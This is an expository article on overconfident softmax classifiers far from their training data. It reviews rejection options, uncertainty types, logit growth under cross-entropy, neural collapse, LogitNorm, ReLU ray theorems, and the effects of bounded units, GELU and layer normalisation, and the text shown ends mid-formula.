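Habib Zadeh and colleagues credit the phrase "rejection by lack of data" to Bottou and Vapnik's *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992). It describes how local classifiers, such as RBF networks, can reject inputs in regions with few or no training examples. Other authors call this distance rejection or novelty rejection. Dalitz describes a simple version that rejects an input if its average distance to the nearest few training examples is too large.

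*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a novelty test can run as a separate filter that rejects inputs before they reach the classifier, because it only has to compare them with the training set. An ambiguity test usually depends on the classifier's output.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues plot the difference on a two-dimensional toy problem. With a softmax output, the 0.9 threshold rejects only strips between the classes, and a higher threshold would just widen them. When RBF units replace the linear output layer of the same MLP, a distance threshold rejects both the ambiguous areas and the large empty regions.

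### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two reasons for rejection roughly match the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from lack of knowledge. Nobody can remove the uncertainty about a fair coin toss by studying the coin. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may also give each answer a probability of one half, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

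*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* gives the example of a digit classifier shown an image that falls between a 1 and a 7, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. An image of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty. A softmax layer by itself can express only aleatoric uncertainty, in this case by dividing its probability between 1 and 7.

The match isn't exact, because Hendrickx and colleagues include errors from an unsuitable model under ambiguity, such as a straight boundary fitted to classes that need a curved one, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about the choice of model as epistemic. Garbage inputs don't fit neatly either. In the Gaussian example, the formula uses the exact means and variances of both classes, so there is nothing left to learn about them, but the two-class posterior at x = 10 still doesn't show whether the input is garbage. *Predictive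 Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) separates "distributional uncertainty", which should be high for out-of-distribution inputs, from data and model uncertainty.

More training data of the same kind may not help. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that more data is guaranteed in theory to reduce epistemic uncertainty only if the data sufficiently covers the input space. A million extra handwritten digits would still leave most of the space of possible images empty.

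### A flawed classifier or a misread output

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier, because safety-critical systems must detect when to use another sensor or involve a doctor. They also argue that a reject option based on the classifier's output can't catch distant inputs classified with near-certainty.

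On the other reading, the classifier correctly estimates the relative probabilities of its classes, and people misread the result as a test of membership. The Gaussian example supports this view. If every input came from one of the two classes, an output of 0.5 at x = 10 would be badly wrong. Hein and colleagues accept that softmax is the correct function for turning logits into class probabilities under the usual training loss. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop assessed novelty with a separate procedure. The same objection applies to outlier detectors that reuse a classifier's scores, since the classifier was trained to compare classes.

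But misreading can't be the whole explanation, because a real network has no information about the shape of its classes far from the training data. The 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ in the example depends on Gaussian tails too extreme to check with any realistic training set. If both classes instead followed Laplace distributions with scale 1, whose tails shrink more slowly, the posterior would still be 0.881 at x = 1, but it would stay there for every larger x. With Cauchy distributions of scale 1, whose tails are heavier still, it would be 0.83 at x = 1 and only 0.60 at x = 10.

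Unequal variances can even change which class is more probable. If the class at −1 had a standard deviation of 2, its posterior at x = 10 would be about 1 − 2×10⁻¹¹. In all these cases, a linear last layer extends the trend it learned near the data, so its extreme confidence may be wrong even for an input that belongs to a known class.

The evidence therefore supports part of each reading. High confidence on garbage doesn't by itself prove that the class comparison is wrong, because garbage has no correct class. But near-certainty where there is no data is unjustified without an independent reason to trust the assumed tails. Lowering confidence there would make the output safer to use, but the output still wouldn't show whether the input belongs to a known class. In the two-class example, Meinke and Hein's approach would give a confidence of about 0.5 at both x = 0, where the known classes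 overlap, and x = 10, where the input is almost certainly garbage. Separating these cases requires a second number, such as the probability that the input belongs to any known class.

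## How training enlarges the confident region

When the last layer's weights are larger, a feature vector can be closer to the boundary and still get high confidence. Ordinary training keeps increasing the size of these weights because a classifier can reduce its training loss by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct, and the simplest way to do so is to scale up its weights.

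### Why the loss has no minimum

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each training example, this loss is −ln p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. It would be zero only at p = 1, which a softmax can never reach. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where the logit gap g is the correct class's logit minus the other class's.

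Training data are linearly separable if some set of weights makes every gap g positive. Suppose three examples have gaps of 1, 2 and 4, for a total loss of 0.458. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles the gaps and cuts the total to 0.145 without changing the boundary or the predicted classes. Each further doubling cuts the loss again, so no finite weights minimise it. If the boundary misclassifies an example, scaling up the weights eventually raises the total, because that example's loss grows.

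A deep network's last layer is linear, so if the network reaches 100% training accuracy, its features for the training data must be linearly separable. From then on, training can always lower the loss by scaling up the last layer's weights.

### Direction and norm

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds in a linear classifier. They proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weight vector is

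w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed vector and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t, if it grows at all. The direction of ŵ is that of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The boundary therefore settles down while the norm of the weights grows without limit. The same holds for softmax classifiers with more than two classes, on almost all separable datasets.

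The maximum margin appears because an example with gap g influences the weights roughly in proportion to exp(−g). Once all the gaps are large, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the gradient, so they determine its direction.

A one-dimensional example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the two classes have one training example each, at z = 1 and z = −1, and the logit gap is wz. With very small steps, gradient descent on the average loss increases w at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(w)). This rate is about exp(−w) for large w, so w ≈ ln t, where t is now the number of steps times the step size. At t = 1,000, w is 6.9 and the confidence at the training examples is 0.999.

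The probability of the wrong class at the training examples therefore falls roughly as 1/t. At z = 5, far beyond the data, the gap is five times as large, so the probability of the other class falls much faster, as 1/t⁵, and is already about 10⁻¹⁵ at t = 1,000.

Soudry and colleagues observed similar growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

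### How the low-confidence strip shrinks

For two classes, let ||w|| be the length of w₁ − w₂. Confidence reaches 95% when the logit gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the strip with confidence below 95% extends 2.94/||w|| on each side of the boundary.

| Norm ||w|| | Strip on each side | Confidence at distance 0.5 | Confidence at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
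| 10 | 0.29 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

All three classifiers can have the same boundary and accuracy. In a real network the features also change during training, so the weight norm alone doesn't show how much of the data falls inside the strip.

### From linear classifiers to ReLU networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property. Once the network fits its training data well enough, the norm of its parameters grows as (ln t)^(1/L). This is slower than in a linear classifier, but the logits scale with the L-th power of the norm, so they still grow as ln t. The direction of the parameters approaches one that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though the margin it gives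 may not be the widest possible.

Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in image classifiers. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, proved that the norm also grows and the direction converges for a broad class of networks that includes residual networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the norm also grows without limit under Adam and Muon, two widely used alternatives to plain gradient descent. This proof applies only to smooth networks, so it doesn't cover networks that use ReLU.

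For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's proof assumes infinitely small training steps. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analysed ordinary steps in a very small case, with two hidden units and three training points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 belong to one class and the point at 0 to the other, so no single threshold separates them. If training stays in the region of weights that contains the perfect classifiers, the logit in favour of the outer class approaches

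(2|x| − 1) ln(ηt) + (1 − |x|) ln 3

where η is the step size and t is the number of steps. The boundary settles at |x| = ½, halfway between the classes, and the logit keeps growing on both sides. Nguyen and colleagues state the formula for x between −1 and 1, but it also holds farther out, because neither hidden unit switches on or off there. When ηt = 1,000, the probability of the inner class is about 0.001 at the training point x = 1 and 9×10⁻¹⁵ at x = 3.

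The growth of the confident region depends on the network fitting its data. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with 16 hidden units to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. In 23 of 30 runs the network fitted the data, but in the other seven every hidden unit ended up inactive. Their theory covers only one-dimensional inputs and fixed output weights.

### No term for inputs outside the training set

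The cross-entropy loss is a sum over training examples, so two classifiers that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if one gives random noise a confidence of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9999. Training changes the confidence on other inputs only as a side effect of changing the shared weights.

Wei and colleagues measured this side effect in 2022 by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tracking the length of its logit vector on CIFAR-10 images and on house numbers from SVHN. The average length grew on both sets, although the network never trained on SVHN, and ended at 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN.

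### Weight decay, early stopping and label smoothing

Three common techniques limit the growth of the logits. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights, such as λw²/2, so the loss has its minimum at finite weights. Early stopping ends training before the weights grow large. Label smoothing moves the target probabilities away from 0 and 1. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss on an example is lowest at a logit gap of 2.94 and rises beyond it.

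The example with training points at z = ±1 shows what each technique does:

| Training method | w | Confidence at z = 1 | Probability of the other class at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, t = 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Early stopping, t = 20 | 2.90 | 0.948 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 5×10⁻⁸ |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.950 | 4×10⁻⁷ |

All three lower the confidence at the training points, but the gap still grows in proportion to z, so the classifier is still nearly certain at z = 5. For the confidence there to stay below 0.95, w would have to be less than 0.59, and the confidence at the training points would then be at most 0.64.

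Early stopping can provably improve calibration. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied noisy labels, where the true probability of a class can be, for example, 0.7. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can still separate the training data perfectly. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the calibration error never falls to zero. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. Choosing that time exactly requires knowing the true weights, so the theorem gives no practical rule for finding it.

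Wu and colleagues also showed that early stopping resembles weight decay. For matched settings, the weight vectors the two methods produce differ in direction by at most 45°, and the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415. Wu and colleagues' calibration guarantee applies only to new inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data.

### Neural collapse

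Training also rearranges the features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets and continued well after the training error had effectively reached zero. They found four related changes, which they named neural collapse:

- The feature vectors of each class contract towards their class mean.
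- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and evenly spaced, so that the cosine between any two approaches −1/(K − 1).
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

These networks were trained with weight decay, so weight decay doesn't prevent collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that label smoothing strengthens collapse. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend appears earlier, across many architectures and tasks.

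In the collapsed arrangement, the training features occupy only K small clusters, and the rest of feature space is empty. Suppose a fully collapsed ten-class network has a logit gap of 14.4 at each class mean and no biases. At the centre of the arrangement, all the logits are equal, so confidence is 0.1. Confidence reaches 0.9 about 30% of the way from the centre to a class mean. On the line between two class means, confidence is below 0.95 only in the middle fifth. Confidence keeps rising beyond a class mean, and the combined probability of the other nine classes falls from 5×10⁻⁶ at the mean to 3×10⁻¹² at twice the mean's distance from the centre.

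Collapse therefore leaves confidence low near the centre and around the boundaries, and very high in the empty space beyond the clusters. Collapse can help or harm outlier detection, depending on where the outliers' features lie.

Evenly spaced weight vectors seem to help softmax confidence detect outliers. In a 2021 experiment, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* fixed the last layer's weight vectors in several arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three digit classes. Every arrangement gave more than 99% accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, softmax confidence separated the digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for three uneven arrangements. The even arrangement has a larger low-confidence region for outliers to fall into.

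The evidence on tight clusters is mixed. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and found that more collapsed layers were better for detecting outliers (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), however, adding a loss term that forced features towards their class centres made detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also associates collapse with poorer separation of outliers, and cites earlier experiments by Haas and colleagues that Harun and colleagues cite as evidence that collapse helps. Comparing layers also can't show that collapse itself improves detection, because layers differ in many other ways.

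### Calibration from 2017 to 2026

Growing logits also affect confidence on ordinary test images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that modern networks were generally overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In 2022, Wei and colleagues measured an error of 3.20% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 11.69% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.66% and 2.18%.

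Recent classifiers still give extreme probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the confidence of three image classifiers while studying how to stop competitors from copying a model through its outputs:

| Dataset | Classes | Median confidence | Median gap between top two logits | Middle 80% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.99999 | 14.4 | 3.9 to 21.0 |
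| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 8.3 | 1.1 to 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 5.5 | 0.7 to 15.0 |

The Tiny-ImageNet classifier was more confident than the CIFAR-100 one despite having twice as many classes. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to its stronger model, which was pretrained on the full ImageNet collection.

These figures measure confidence, not calibration error, and most of the confident answers may well be correct. But the most confident half of the CIFAR-10 predictions would be calibrated only if fewer than one in 100,000 were wrong, and the dataset's 10,000 test images are too few to check that.

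### Logit normalisation

Wei and colleagues' remedy, LogitNorm, removes the benefit of scaling up the logits. During training, it divides the logit vector f by its own length and by a constant τ before applying the softmax:

loss = −ln softmax(f / (τ||f||)) for the correct class

Doubling f also doubles ||f||, so the loss doesn't change. Training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of f. The constant τ has to be small because the minimum possible loss rises with τ. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can't fall below 0.797, even on a perfectly classified example. For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04.

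The 2022 tests used confidence scores computed from the ordinary, unnormalised logits, with results averaged over six outlier datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, and the AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.969. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, at 94.69% compared with 94.75%.

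Small logits alone don't explain LogitNorm's improvement. Wei and colleagues also added a penalty on the length of the logit vector to the ordinary loss. This shortened the average logit vector to 1.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 on SVHN, but the AUROC across the six outlier datasets fell to 0.733. With LogitNorm the average lengths were 1.48 and 0.49, so the SVHN outliers had much shorter logit vectors than the CIFAR-10 images, and correspondingly lower confidence.

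LogitNorm improved the ranking but made the raw probabilities much too low. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 66.95% and its accuracy was 94.69%, which implies an average confidence of about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% for ordinary training. The last layer is still linear, so LogitNorm gives low confidence only to outliers whose feature vectors are short or close to a boundary.

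LogitNorm's advantage is also smaller for near outliers, which resemble the training data. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, tested it on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, using softmax confidence as the score. LogitNorm raised the AUROC on far outliers from 0.852 to 0.915 but lowered it on near outliers from 0.760 to 0.746. They also found that LogitNorm squeezes the features into a few directions and towards the origin. Their own version divides the logits by the average distance to the decision boundaries instead of by their length. It reached 0.932 on far outliers and 0.769 on near ones, where it beat ordinary training by 0.009.

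## How hidden layers carry far inputs away from the boundary

Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, under one mild condition, confidence in a single class approaches 1 along almost every straight line out from the origin. An input far from all the training data can still get low confidence if the hidden layers place its feature vector close to a boundary, but this is the exception in ReLU networks.

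### One affine map in each region

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to one affine map (a linear function plus a constant):

logits = Vx + a

For a network with two hidden layers, V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' weight matrices, and S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. V has one row per class, and row vₖ gives the effect of each input feature on the logit of class k.

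All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region. Within it, each unit's state corresponds to one linear inequality on the input, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. For three layers of 256 units, the limit is about 10²³¹.

Hein and colleagues point out that the same description applies to convolutional layers, residual connections, and average and max pooling. It also applies to the maxout networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on noise, and to batch normalisation, which at test time only multiplies each activation by one fixed number and adds another.

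### Following a ray outwards

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues first prove that every such ray eventually enters a region and stays there. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must at some point cross its last border.

Beyond that border V and a no longer change, so the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, a straight line in α with slope vₖ·x. If class i has the largest slope, the confidence in it is

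1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x − (aᵢ − aⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every slope difference (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x is positive, so every exponential shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1. The constants aᵢ − aⱼ can delay this but can't prevent it.

Once the ray is in its last region, the feature vector also moves along a straight line in feature space. Its distance from the hyperplane between classes i and j grows by (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x / ||wᵢ − wⱼ|| for each unit of α. With temperature scaling, the confidence still approaches 1. A temperature of 10 makes all the slopes ten times smaller, so α must be roughly ten times larger to reach the same confidence. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of RBF networks approaches 1/K far from the training data.

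### An enclosed class and an open one

A ReLU network can draw a closed boundary around a class and still be confident on inputs far outside it. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to |x|. If the logit of class A is 2 and the logit of class B is |x|, the logit gap for B over A is |x| − 2. The training points of class A lie near 0, and those of class B near 3 and −3.

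| x | Feature vector | Logit gap for B over A | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −2 | A | 0.88 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 1 | B | 0.73 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 1 | B | 0.73 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 8 | B | 0.9997 |

Class A occupies only the interval between −2 and 2. The input x = 10 is 7 away from the nearest training point, but the network assigns it to class B with a confidence of 0.9997, compared with 0.73 at B's training points. The feature vector of x = 10 is 5.7 from the hyperplane, while those of the training points are 0.7 from it.

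The closed boundary around class A puts all distant inputs in class B. No classifier of this kind can enclose every class, because it assigns every input off the boundary to some class, and a finite number of bounded regions can't fill an unbounded space.

The network could in principle stop B's confidence from growing. Two more hidden units, max(0, x − 3) and max(0, −x − 3), each with a weight of −1 in B's logit, would hold the gap at 1 and the confidence at 0.73 everywhere beyond |x| = 3. But this works only if the slopes cancel exactly. With weights of −0.99, the gap would still rise by 0.01 per unit of distance and would reach 8 at |x| = 703. The training loss has no term for inputs that far out, so it doesn't favour exact cancellation.

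### Where the theorem's conditions fail

Hein and colleagues assume that no two rows of V are identical in any region. They call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output were constant.

Taken literally, though, the condition fails for a common type of MLP. Suppose a ReLU network takes 784 pixels as input and has 256 units in its first hidden layer, with linearly independent weight vectors. A system of 256 independent linear equations in 784 unknowns has a solution, so there is a direction x in which wᵢ·x = −1 for every unit. Far enough along this direction, all 256 units output zero. The input then has no effect on later layers, so V is all zeros, and the logits and confidence stay constant at values determined by the later biases.

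Such directions exist, but they seem extremely rare. If the weights were random and symmetric around zero, a given direction would switch off each unit with probability one half, and all 256 with probability about 10⁻⁷⁷. Trained weights aren't random, but the true share of such directions would have to be dozens of orders of magnitude larger to matter. Hein and colleagues also note that a region that violates the condition affects only the rays that end in it.

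The argument can fail less drastically if only the two leading classes have identical rows. The gap between their logits then stays at aᵢ − aⱼ, and the confidence levels off at a value between 0.5 and 1.

The theorem also leaves out directions in which the two largest slopes tie even though the rows differ, such as a direction parallel to a decision boundary. These directions take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. The theorem does cover directions close to a tie, which take up some volume, but inputs in those directions need more scaling to reach a given confidence. Halving the slope difference roughly doubles the α needed.

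### Scaling only some of the inputs

Real inputs rarely grow in every feature at once. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a version of the theorem in which a single feature grows and the others stay fixed. The input again ends up in one region, where the class whose logit rises fastest with that feature eventually has the largest logit.

Ulmer and Cinà's proof requires V to have no zero entries and the column for the growing feature to have no repeated values. The second condition fails if a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. On a synthetic dataset with two features, about 6.3% of the points they plotted had a V with at least one zero, and all of these points were in one outer region. The conditions are stricter than necessary, because confidence tends to 1 whenever a single class has the largest slope, even if some other slope is zero.

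*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extended the theorem to the case where any subset of the inputs grows and the rest stay fixed. The fixed inputs add a constant to each first-layer unit, which acts as an extra bias, so the network is an ordinary ReLU network in the growing inputs alone.

The growing input in their application is time. They trained a ReLU classifier to predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date, using scans from 2005 to 2008. On test scans from the same period, the calibration error was 0.10. It rose to 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and to 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. These later sets contain only 92 and 11 observations, and the patients' brains had changed as well as the dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time input.

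Hoffmann and Klein also ran a larger simulation with ten disease stages and trained the network on data from April 2019 to June 2020. Its accuracy was 78% within that period but only 14% in the years before and after, where the calibration error was 0.64. The calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the average confidence was at most 78%. The network was far too confident for its accuracy, but its average confidence was still well below the theorem's limit of 1.

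### How far is far enough

The theorem guarantees high confidence somewhere along almost every ray, but it doesn't give the distance at which this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that ReLU networks start to behave linearly very close to the training data. They trained MLPs to predict numerical values and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case.

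Xu and colleagues point out that the finite number of regions only implies that the network eventually becomes linear along a ray, not that it does so quickly. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss, they proved that the slope along a ray quickly approaches a constant, with an error proportional to 1/t at distance t. The proof doesn't cover softmax classifiers, but their experiments showed the same linear behaviour in networks of various depths and widths.

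Linear extrapolation can be correct, as it is for two Gaussian classes with equal variances, whose log-odds are linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere if its training data covers all directions. But if the variances are unequal, the log-odds are quadratic, and the ReLU networks in their experiments failed to extrapolate quadratic functions.

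In 2018, Hein and colleagues measured the distance for ordinary classifiers, using a LeNet for MNIST and ResNets for three other datasets. They generated 10,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied every pixel of each image by a factor α, and searched for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. Most of the resulting pixel values were outside the valid range, so they also projected the images back by setting every value above 1 to 1.

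| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

As the theorem predicts, scaling always produced a confident answer, even though all four networks were trained with weight decay, a common way to limit the weights. The required factor varied widely. A typical noise image had to be multiplied by only 1.5 for the MNIST network but by 28 for the SVHN network, which takes it far beyond any valid image.

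The theorem doesn't explain the results in the last column, because projection moves an image off its ray. Projection also makes the images nearly white. With a factor of 8.1, every pixel value that started above 0.12 ends up at 1, so about 88% of the values reach the maximum. With a factor of 28.1, about 96% do. The projected images are still valid, but the classifier's high confidence on them is little evidence of how it treats ordinary noise.

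*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested fully connected ReLU classifiers on a problem with two features and two overlapping classes. In one dataset, most training points lay within 30 of the origin. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, most types of network gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1.

Such extreme probabilities can be correct if every input must belong to one of the two classes. The distances in each class follow a gamma distribution, and one class is more spread out than the other. The formulas for these distributions give a true posterior of about 1 − 2×10⁻¹¹ for the wider class at a distance of 100.

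In a second experiment, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from three of the four types of neural network still varied greatly with direction and training settings. These networks had extended small accidental trends in the training data, or in their initial weights, into regions with no training data to correct them.

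### Open and closed boundaries

Long before ReLU networks became common, Gori and Scarselli (1998) studied the shape of these regions for MLPs with sigmoid units in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* In a verification task, the classifier has to accept one class, such as genuine banknotes, and reject everything else. Scarselli notes that nobody could collect every possible image that doesn't show a 5-euro note. The accepted region should therefore be bounded, so that inputs very different from the training examples fall outside it.

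Gori and Scarselli proved that a sigmoidal MLP with no more hidden units than inputs always has open separation surfaces, so it can't enclose a class in a bounded region. The reason is easiest to see with straight boundaries. Two lines can't enclose an area in a plane, but three can form a triangle. In d dimensions, enclosing a point takes at least d + 1 hyperplanes.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, extended the result to networks of any depth. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every class's region is unbounded. This holds for ReLU and for any continuous activation function that always increases or always decreases. The one-input network above needed two hidden units to enclose class A, one more than the number of inputs.

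A ReLU network with 784 input pixels and 256 units per layer therefore has no closed regions. This matters less for valid images, because their pixel values are confined to a box. Within the box, the theorem implies only that each piece of a region reaches the edge, and a digit image with even one fully black or white pixel is already on the edge. The theorem doesn't apply to most convolutional networks, because their first layer has more activations than the network has inputs.

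The surfaces can be closed when a network has more hidden units than inputs, but Gori and Scarselli proved that deciding whether they are closed is NP-hard. No known method can decide this for every network without its running time growing impractically fast as the network gets larger.

Similar questions about ReLU networks are also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region, and so computes something other than a single affine function, is NP-complete. Both results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easy to check, as the one-input example shows.

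Gori and Scarselli concluded that MLPs are not adequate for tasks that require reliable rejection. That conclusion still seems right for an MLP that can reject inputs only through its class boundaries. Distant inputs fall on the rejected side in a verification task with a closed surface around the accepted class, but a classifier with ten digit classes and no class for garbage assigns them to one of the digits.

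### Sigmoid and tanh units

Sigmoid and tanh units have bounded outputs (between −1 and 1 for tanh), so they can't push a feature vector arbitrarily far from a boundary. Along a ray, each first-layer unit approaches one of its limits, depending on the sign of w·x, so the input to all later layers approaches a constant and confidence levels off instead of rising to 1.

With tanh features, confidence can still level off at a very high value. The logit gap between two classes can be as large as the sum of the absolute weight differences, plus any difference in bias. With 256 features and weight differences of 0.05, that sum is 12.8, which allows a confidence of 0.999997.

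Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured such a plateau in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained a network with 64 sigmoid units to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3, where x² is at most 9. Outside that range, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This was a regression network, but a logit gap of 20 in a two-class classifier would give a confidence of about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹.

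Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh in their classifiers. Some of the networks then gave less confident predictions far from the data without losing accuracy, but the improvement wasn't consistent across datasets or amounts of training data. They concluded that bounded units such as tanh are not a robust solution.

### GELU units

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. It multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, so its output is close to t for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In 2020, Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

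Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually grows in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in only one. In their network of 64 GELU units trained on x², the 34 units with positive input weights dominated on the right, where the output had a slope of 5.50. The 30 with negative input weights dominated on the left, where the slope was −5.93. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output flattened to a constant on the left.

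In classifiers without layer normalisation, wherever a ReLU network's logit gap grows without limit, so does the gap of a GELU network with the same weights. The GELU and ReLU functions never differ by more than about 0.17, so the two networks' first-layer activations differ by at most that much. Each later layer multiplies the difference by fixed weights and adds at most another 0.17. The final logits therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the input.

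In the one-input example, the outputs of two GELU units with opposite input weights add up to x·erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function. At x = 10 the sum equals 10 to many decimal places, so the confidence in class B is still 0.9997.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, limits the logits more directly. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. The squares of the n normalised features then add up to n, so the feature norm is always √n. If the normalisation comes just before the output layer, moving an input outwards can't lengthen its feature vector. Along a ray, an unnormalised ReLU feature vector grows in a fixed direction, while the normalised vector approaches a fixed point that depends on that direction.

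The fixed norm puts a cap on the logit gap. Leaving aside the biases and the learned scale that usually follows normalisation, the gap between classes i and j is

gap = ||wᵢ − wⱼ|| × √n × cos θ

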